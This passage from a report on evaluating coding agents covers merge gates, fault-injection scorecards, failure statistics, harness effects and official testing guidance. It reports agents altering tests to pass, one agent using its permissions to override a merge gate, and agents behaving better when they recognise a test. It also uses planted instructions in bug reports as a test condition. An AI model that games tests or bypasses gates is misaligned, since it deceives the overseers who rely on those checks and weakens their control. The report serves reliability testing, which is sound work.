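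A real gate can catch only what its checks cover. When a test is wrong, the gate blocks the correct change and lets the cheating one through. It can also miss the unneeded edits that FixedBench counts, because those edits may leave every test passing.

Human reviewers also approve changes that don't deliver what they promise. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 changes that agents had submitted to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. Only 11% of the agents' performance fixes in the wider study included a performance test or benchmark, so maintainers often had little measured evidence.

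The agent's own refusal is valuable because the agent has information the gate lacks, such as whether it guessed at a requirement or opened the page it redesigned. It can also stop before it uses up a reviewer's time. But a developer can't rely on that refusal without testing the agent first.

The two work best together, as the earlier figures illustrate. Suppose a gate catches two thirds of bad changes and never blocks a good one.

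| | Good changes shipped | Bad changes shipped | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent with the gate | 70 | 10 | −20 |
| Cautious agent without the gate | 57 | 3 | +30 |
| Cautious agent with the gate | 57 | 1 | +48 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. The bad changes that a cautious agent still ships are the ones that looked right to it, and they may also pass the gate's tests. The benefit is likely to be greater if someone other than the agent writes those tests.

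An agent needs an honest way to submit work that can't pass the gate. If its only options are to pass or fail, it has a reason to alter the tests, as GPT-5 often did before it was given a way to ask for help. A team can let the agent mark a change as unverified, so that it goes to a person and cannot merge automatically. The agent's account should also not have permission to override the gate or edit its tests, since Meiklejohn's agent used that kind of permission.

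A merge gate can hide how an agent behaves, because a careless agent and a cautious one may both end up with clean merges. A tester should record what the agent tries to merge as well as what gets through, and repeat some runs in a disposable copy of the project with the gate switched off.

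## Turning test results into a judgement of maturity

After testing an agent, a team must use the pass rates to decide what to let it do. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The team's decision therefore applies only to the configuration and kind of work tested. For example, an agent that fixes small bugs carefully may still be careless with database migrations.

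### A worked scorecard

Every number in this example is invented. A team wants an agent to fix small bugs in an online shop. The agent can edit one repository but can't merge its own changes. The team picks 20 bugs and runs the agent on each one three times without a fault and three times under each of five faults, which makes 60 runs per condition and 360 in total.

| Failure condition | Expected response | Measure | Threshold | Result (invented) |
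|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread context: a project note is out of date | Check the note against the code, or ask | Runs that catch the conflict before submitting | 80% | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Failed tool: the agent can't write to a file it needs | Diagnose the block, save the work, ask for access | Runs that end with a specific request | 80% | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Planted instructions: a comment in the bug report | Ignore the comment, continue, tell the developer | Runs that do all three | 80% | 49 of 60 (82%) |
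| Interruption: inherited work that wrongly claims to be finished | Check the work against the request | Runs that repair or report the fault | 70% | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Exhausted budget: tests still fail at the cap | Save the edits and mark them as unfinished | Runs that leave a correct status note | 90% | 57 of 60 (95%) |

The runs without a fault identify agents that pass the other runs by being too cautious. Here the agent solved 48 of these 60 runs. In four of the 60, it asked for help needlessly or withheld a correct fix, which was within the limit of six the team had set.

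The agent meets four thresholds and clearly misses the one for interruptions. The team could let it fix new bugs, with a person reviewing each change, but not take over unfinished work. Alternatively, the harness could always start the agent from a clean copy of the project, so the weakness would rarely matter.

Reviewers will agree more often if they record what they can see in the trajectory. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tells its raters to write "modified the wrong file" instead of "failed to understand the task". It also tells them not to blame an agent for a missing permission that it ran into and reported.

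A threshold should come from the number of failures the team can absorb:

threshold = 1 − tolerable failures / (number of tasks × share of tasks with the fault)

Suppose the agent will handle 1,000 bugs a year, 4% of them involve an outdated note, and reviewers can cope with eight wrong fixes a year from that cause. The agent can mishandle at most eight of those 40 bugs, so the threshold is 80% handled correctly. A team with fewer outdated notes could set a lower threshold.

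Sixty runs leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's true success rate. The 95% interval for 51 successes out of 60 is 74% to 92%, so the true rate may be below the threshold the agent appears to meet. The interval for 27 out of 60 is 33% to 58%, so there is little doubt that this result falls short. For the whole interval to be above 80%, the agent would need at least 55 successes.

Comparing two agents takes far more runs. A team would need roughly 900 runs of each agent to tell an 85% success rate from an 80% one. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) similarly concludes that picking the best action for recovering from a failure takes hundreds or thousands of attempts per action when success rates differ by 5 to 10 points. Small gaps between agents on a scorecard should usually count as ties.

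### Hard limits for rare, severe failures

Some failures are too costly to average with the rest. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

risk = chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

Suppose one agent leaves a stray file behind in 10% of runs, which costs $5 to clean up, and another deletes the customer database in 0.1% of runs, which costs $200,000. The second agent would rank higher on average pass rate because it breaks the rules a hundredth as often, but its expected cost is $200 per run, compared with 50 cents for the first.

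The formula is hard to use when most violations are trivial and a few are disastrous, a pattern Pan and colleagues say is common with agents. The average severity then depends on events that may never occur during testing. In 300 runs, the second agent has a 74% chance of never deleting the database, so the team would probably record an average severity far below the true one.

Severe failures therefore need hard limits that are separate from any average score, as Rabanser and colleagues do for safety. For the shop, the team might list leaking a password, disabling a test or permission to get past a block, and destroying a colleague's uncommitted work as severe failures. An agent that does any of these even once fails, whatever its other results.

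Seeing no failures in testing is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails at a true rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate still plausible |
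|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because teams may be tempted to trust an agent after a handful of good results. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and points out that nobody had derived the number ten. It also notes that if a person reviewed those ten actions and rejected the bad ones, the clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer, who no longer checks the agent's actions once it runs unattended.

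A team should count only the runs in which the failure could have happened. The agent leaked no passwords in the example's 360 runs, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.8% on the leak rate. But if the agent had a reason to leak one only in the 60 runs with planted instructions, the limit is about 5%.

The runs also have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same bug tend to have the same result. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attempts per bug and ρ is the correlation between them. With three attempts per bug and a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs count as about 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to 10%. Testing 60 different bugs once each would be better than testing 20 bugs three times each.

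Small risks add up over many actions, as they do over repeated attacks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that a 0.5% failure rate per action gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for agents rest on assumptions that audits don't test, such as the assumption that the agent will meet the same conditions in use as in the test.

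Each failure in testing increases the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is acceptable. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies a different kind of AI system, demonstrating a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. These numbers hold only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance and doesn't keep adding runs until the rate looks acceptable. If a failure is severe, the team should find the cause, change the configuration and start counting again rather than add runs.

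No ordinary team can run enough tests to show that a failure happens at most once in 10,000 runs, because that would take about 30,000 runs without the failure. When a failure has to be that rare, the team should use permissions to make it impossible.

### Recoverability and governability

The harm from a severe failure depends partly on how quickly someone can undo it. Pan and colleagues take the four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues proposed (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and add two more for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

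Recoverability is people's ability to detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure and to recover from it, and how often rollbacks work. If the shop can restore its database in ten minutes, a deletion might cost $500 instead of $200,000, and the team could reasonably accept a less proven agent.

Governability concerns whether people can audit and constrain an agent's decisions over time. A tester could pick 20 of a coding agent's changes at random and try to trace each to a request, a model version and a permission. The tester could also revoke a permission during a run and check whether the agent loses access at once.

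The behaviours on the scorecard affect both recoverability and auditability. An agent that stops at a safe point makes recovery easier, and one that explains itself accurately is easier to audit. But both probably depend more on backups, logs and access controls, so a good result on either doesn't show that the agent is careful. A team should record these results beside the scorecard and not let them raise the agent's marks.

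Pan and colleagues offer these two dimensions as questions to ask, without thresholds, so for now they are more useful as a checklist than as a scale. The three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated vehicle sensors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the field records needed for similar case studies of agents.

### A score, a profile or levels

Reducing the scorecard to one number would give the same score to agents that suit different jobs. The agent behaved well in 240 of its 300 runs with a fault, or 80%. An agent that behaved well in 48 of 60 runs under every condition would also score 80%, though it would be much better at resuming work and somewhat worse at asking for access. A third agent could score 80% while obeying planted instructions in half the runs that contained them.

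Weighting the conditions doesn't solve this, because the right weights depend on the work. Interruptions matter far more in a two-week migration than in a ten-minute fix. Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall reliability score, but they call their choice of metrics and weights subjective and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their purpose.

A profile reports each result separately. It takes longer to read than a single score, and readers often can't rank two agents because each is better at something. This matters little when a team is deciding whether to use an agent for one job. The team needs to know whether the agent meets every threshold for that job, so its weakest relevant result counts for more than its average.

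Ordered levels, like the five in the Capability Maturity Model, are easier to remember and to write into a contract, but they make sense only if the abilities come in a fixed order. An agent that passes or fails each of the four behaviours in this report can have 16 different results. A fixed order allows only five of them, from passing none to passing all four.

The example agent stops well but resumes badly. If resuming belongs to level 2 and stopping to level 3, the agent is rated level 1 and gets no credit for stopping well. If the order were reversed, the same behaviour would earn it level 2. Published results don't suggest a natural order. The model most likely to finish a blocked run honestly in *ImpasseBench* rarely asked for help, and Claude Opus 5.5 never followed the replayed GitHub attacks but also never warned anyone about them.

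To find out whether agents develop the four behaviours in a fixed order, researchers would have to test many agents on all four and count how many fit the same order. Until someone does, maturity levels would mostly reflect the preferences of whoever defined them.

Levels of permission are easier to defend, because each one includes the risks of the one before. The requirements below are also invented.

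| Permission | Requirement | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix new bugs, with a person reviewing every change | All thresholds except interruption, and no severe failure | Yes |
| Also take over unfinished work | The interruption threshold as well | Not yet |
| Also merge without review | Higher thresholds, and 300 independent clean runs for each severe failure | Not yet |

Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations set minimum scores before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, and demand more of agents that work without supervision. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable where nobody checks its work.

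### What official guidance covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main public body working on agent testing in the United States. Its drafts help with test methods, but none appears to set pass marks for how a coding agent behaves when something goes wrong.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2 in January 2026, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated testing of language models and agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft cautions that automated benchmarks work less well when conditions change or a person takes part. Both are common in tests of conduct, for instance when an agent asks a developer for access. Princeton researchers sent NIST their findings on agent reliability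 in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026).

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, published its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Most of the scorecard falls into both categories. For agents, the guidance refers readers to AI 800-2 and the study by Rabanser and colleagues, among other sources.

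The closest fit is probably NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026). It describes how an organisation can build its own assessment in four stages, starting from its objectives. It covers agents but leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. A broader standard may follow, since NIST has outlined a text on AI testing for the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, but NIST doesn't expect that text to prescribe specific methods.

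Other work concerns security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, shared protocols, and research on agent identity. In October, NIST staff and a co-author published ten principles on how agents should identify themselves and obtain access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which supports enforcing hard limits through permissions.

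Also in October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on agents that escape their limits during training or testing. It defines a control incident as a significant "uninstructed" action that breaks the operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes actions caused by planted instructions, because those count as instructed. A team that copied the definition into its scorecard would miss planted instructions, one of the five failure conditions.

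All of this guidance is voluntary or still in draft. Schemes from other standards bodies and commercial certifiers may go further, but a buyer should check whether a certificate covers the agent's behaviour or only its security controls.

### How much belongs to the harness

There is good evidence that the scorecard describes the harness as much as the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. The help tool in *ImpasseBench* also changed how agents ended blocked runs.

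The harness seems to matter much less for success at coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, so it would exhaust a fixed budget sooner in the first.

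A team can estimate how much the harness affects its results by testing at least two models in each of two harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits each score into an overall average, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction, and the variation between repeated runs. The interaction shows whether a harness suits one model better than another. These invented figures show how often agents ask for specific help when blocked.

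| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model Y | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Model X is 5 points above the overall average and Harness 1 is 10 points above it. If these effects just added together, Model X in Harness 1 would score 80%. It scores 90%, so the interaction is 10 points. Summing the squared effects over the four cells gives 100 for the model, 400 for the harness and 400 for the interaction. The harness and the interaction together account for 800 of the 900, or 89%, if repeated runs don't vary. But changing the harness doesn't change Model Y's score, so the 89% mostly reflects how strongly Model X depends on its harness.

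Models and harnesses interact in practice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that consistently led across seven models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed two other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The gap was linked to OpenCode not continuing responses that were cut off at the length limit. Cuadron and Gupta found that GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that should have kept passing in 26% of task chains in one harness and in 36% to 62% in three others. They call this a property of the model, but it seems more accurate to attribute it to the combination of model and harness.

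The best reply to the objection is to accept it and judge the pair, as Vats and Golev recommend. A developer uses a model and a harness together, and a failure costs the same whichever of them caused it. This reply is less helpful to someone choosing a model for several harnesses, who would have to test each pair. It also makes verdicts short-lived, because popular harnesses release more than two updates a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*

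### Training to the test and recognising it

Once a scorecard influences which agents people buy, developers have a reason to train for it. That training does some good if it teaches an agent to ask for access whenever it is blocked. It becomes a problem when the agent learns to handle only the faults included in the test.

A tester can check for this by holding back some kinds of fault. Suppose an agent asks for help in 93% of runs with a read-only file, which public benchmarks include, but in only 60% of runs with an expired software licence, which public benchmarks leave out. The agent has probably learned how to handle the familiar fault better than it has learned the general principle, though the new fault may also be harder to recognise. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new conditions, and they warn that developers can raise reliability scores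 without fixing the underlying faults.

Agents can also exploit a test while taking it. NIST notes that agents that can run code have many unintended ways to complete a task. Its suggested practices include reading transcripts for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks, and stating clearly what the agent may do. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

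An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the transcripts may not show it. A project with one bug, one broken tool and no other activity looks artificial. It helps to use copies of real projects and inject faults that the team has met in ordinary work. The team can then compare test results with its logs. If an agent reports 93% of blocks in tests but only 60% of those it meets at work, the tests are either recognisable or unrealistic, and the team should rely on the lower figure either way.

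This comparison works for common faults but not for severe ones, which may never appear in the logs. An agent can also recognise a test without writing that it has, just as the models in Anthropic's experiment often didn't mention the hints they had used, so a clean transcript doesn't show that the agent was unaware of the test. No test can rule out that an agent behaves well only when tested, which is another reason to enforce hard limits through permissions.

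### The agent or the delivery process

Some engineers would rather judge the process that delivers the software than the agent. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?* argues that code from agents should go through the same testing, review and approval as code from people. The vice-president of product at Gearset wrote the article, and Gearset benefits from this view because it sells tools for releasing software.

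That is sensible for changes that reach the pipeline. But an agent can leak a password or delete data while it works on a change, before any reviewer sees the result. Reviewers can also be overwhelmed by the number of changes. In the article's example, a team that used to review ten changes suddenly has 40. At half an hour each, that is 20 hours of review instead of five. Reviewers can focus that time on unverified work if the agent marks it correctly, but they have to check everything if the agent marks it all as finished.

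The article also says that agents should earn responsibility as new employees do, by showing that they can handle it. A team can't follow that advice without a record of how each agent behaves.

The objection is strongest when an agent works in an isolated copy of the project, has no access to secrets and can affect the outside world only through the pipeline. Most bad conduct then wastes time or money but does little other harm. Safety in that case comes mostly from the process, so the team could reasonably run a shorter set of tests, but it would need to run the full set before giving the agent wider access.

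### When to test again

Pan and colleagues say that the team should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retest the parts it affects. The difficulty is deciding which parts a change affects.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All of them |
| Harness update | A short check of every line, and full tests of any part that changed |
| New tool | Failed tools and planted instructions, because the tool can break and can bring in outsiders' text |
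| New permission | Severe failures first, because the agent can now do harm that was impossible before |
| New standing instructions | Misread context and exhausted budget, plus false alarms in runs without a fault |
| New kind of work | All of them, on new tasks |

A check needs very few runs if it only has to catch large changes. Suppose an agent asks for help in 93% of blocked runs. After each harness update, the team repeats ten of these runs and investigates if the agent fails to ask for help in three or more. This raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate has dropped to 50%, the check catches it about 95% of the time, but it catches a drop to 80% only about a third of the time. The team therefore still needs to run the full test periodically. This applies even if nothing seems to have changed, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

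A severe failure in real use should also trigger new tests. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. This advice is mainly for companies that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that use them.

Between tests, the team should record how much work the agent does as well as how often it fails. In Pan and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times during tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019, while Zoox's did so only 58 times. But Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high. A rise to ten incidents a month could mean that an agent has become less reliable, or that the team has started giving it five times as many bugs to fix.
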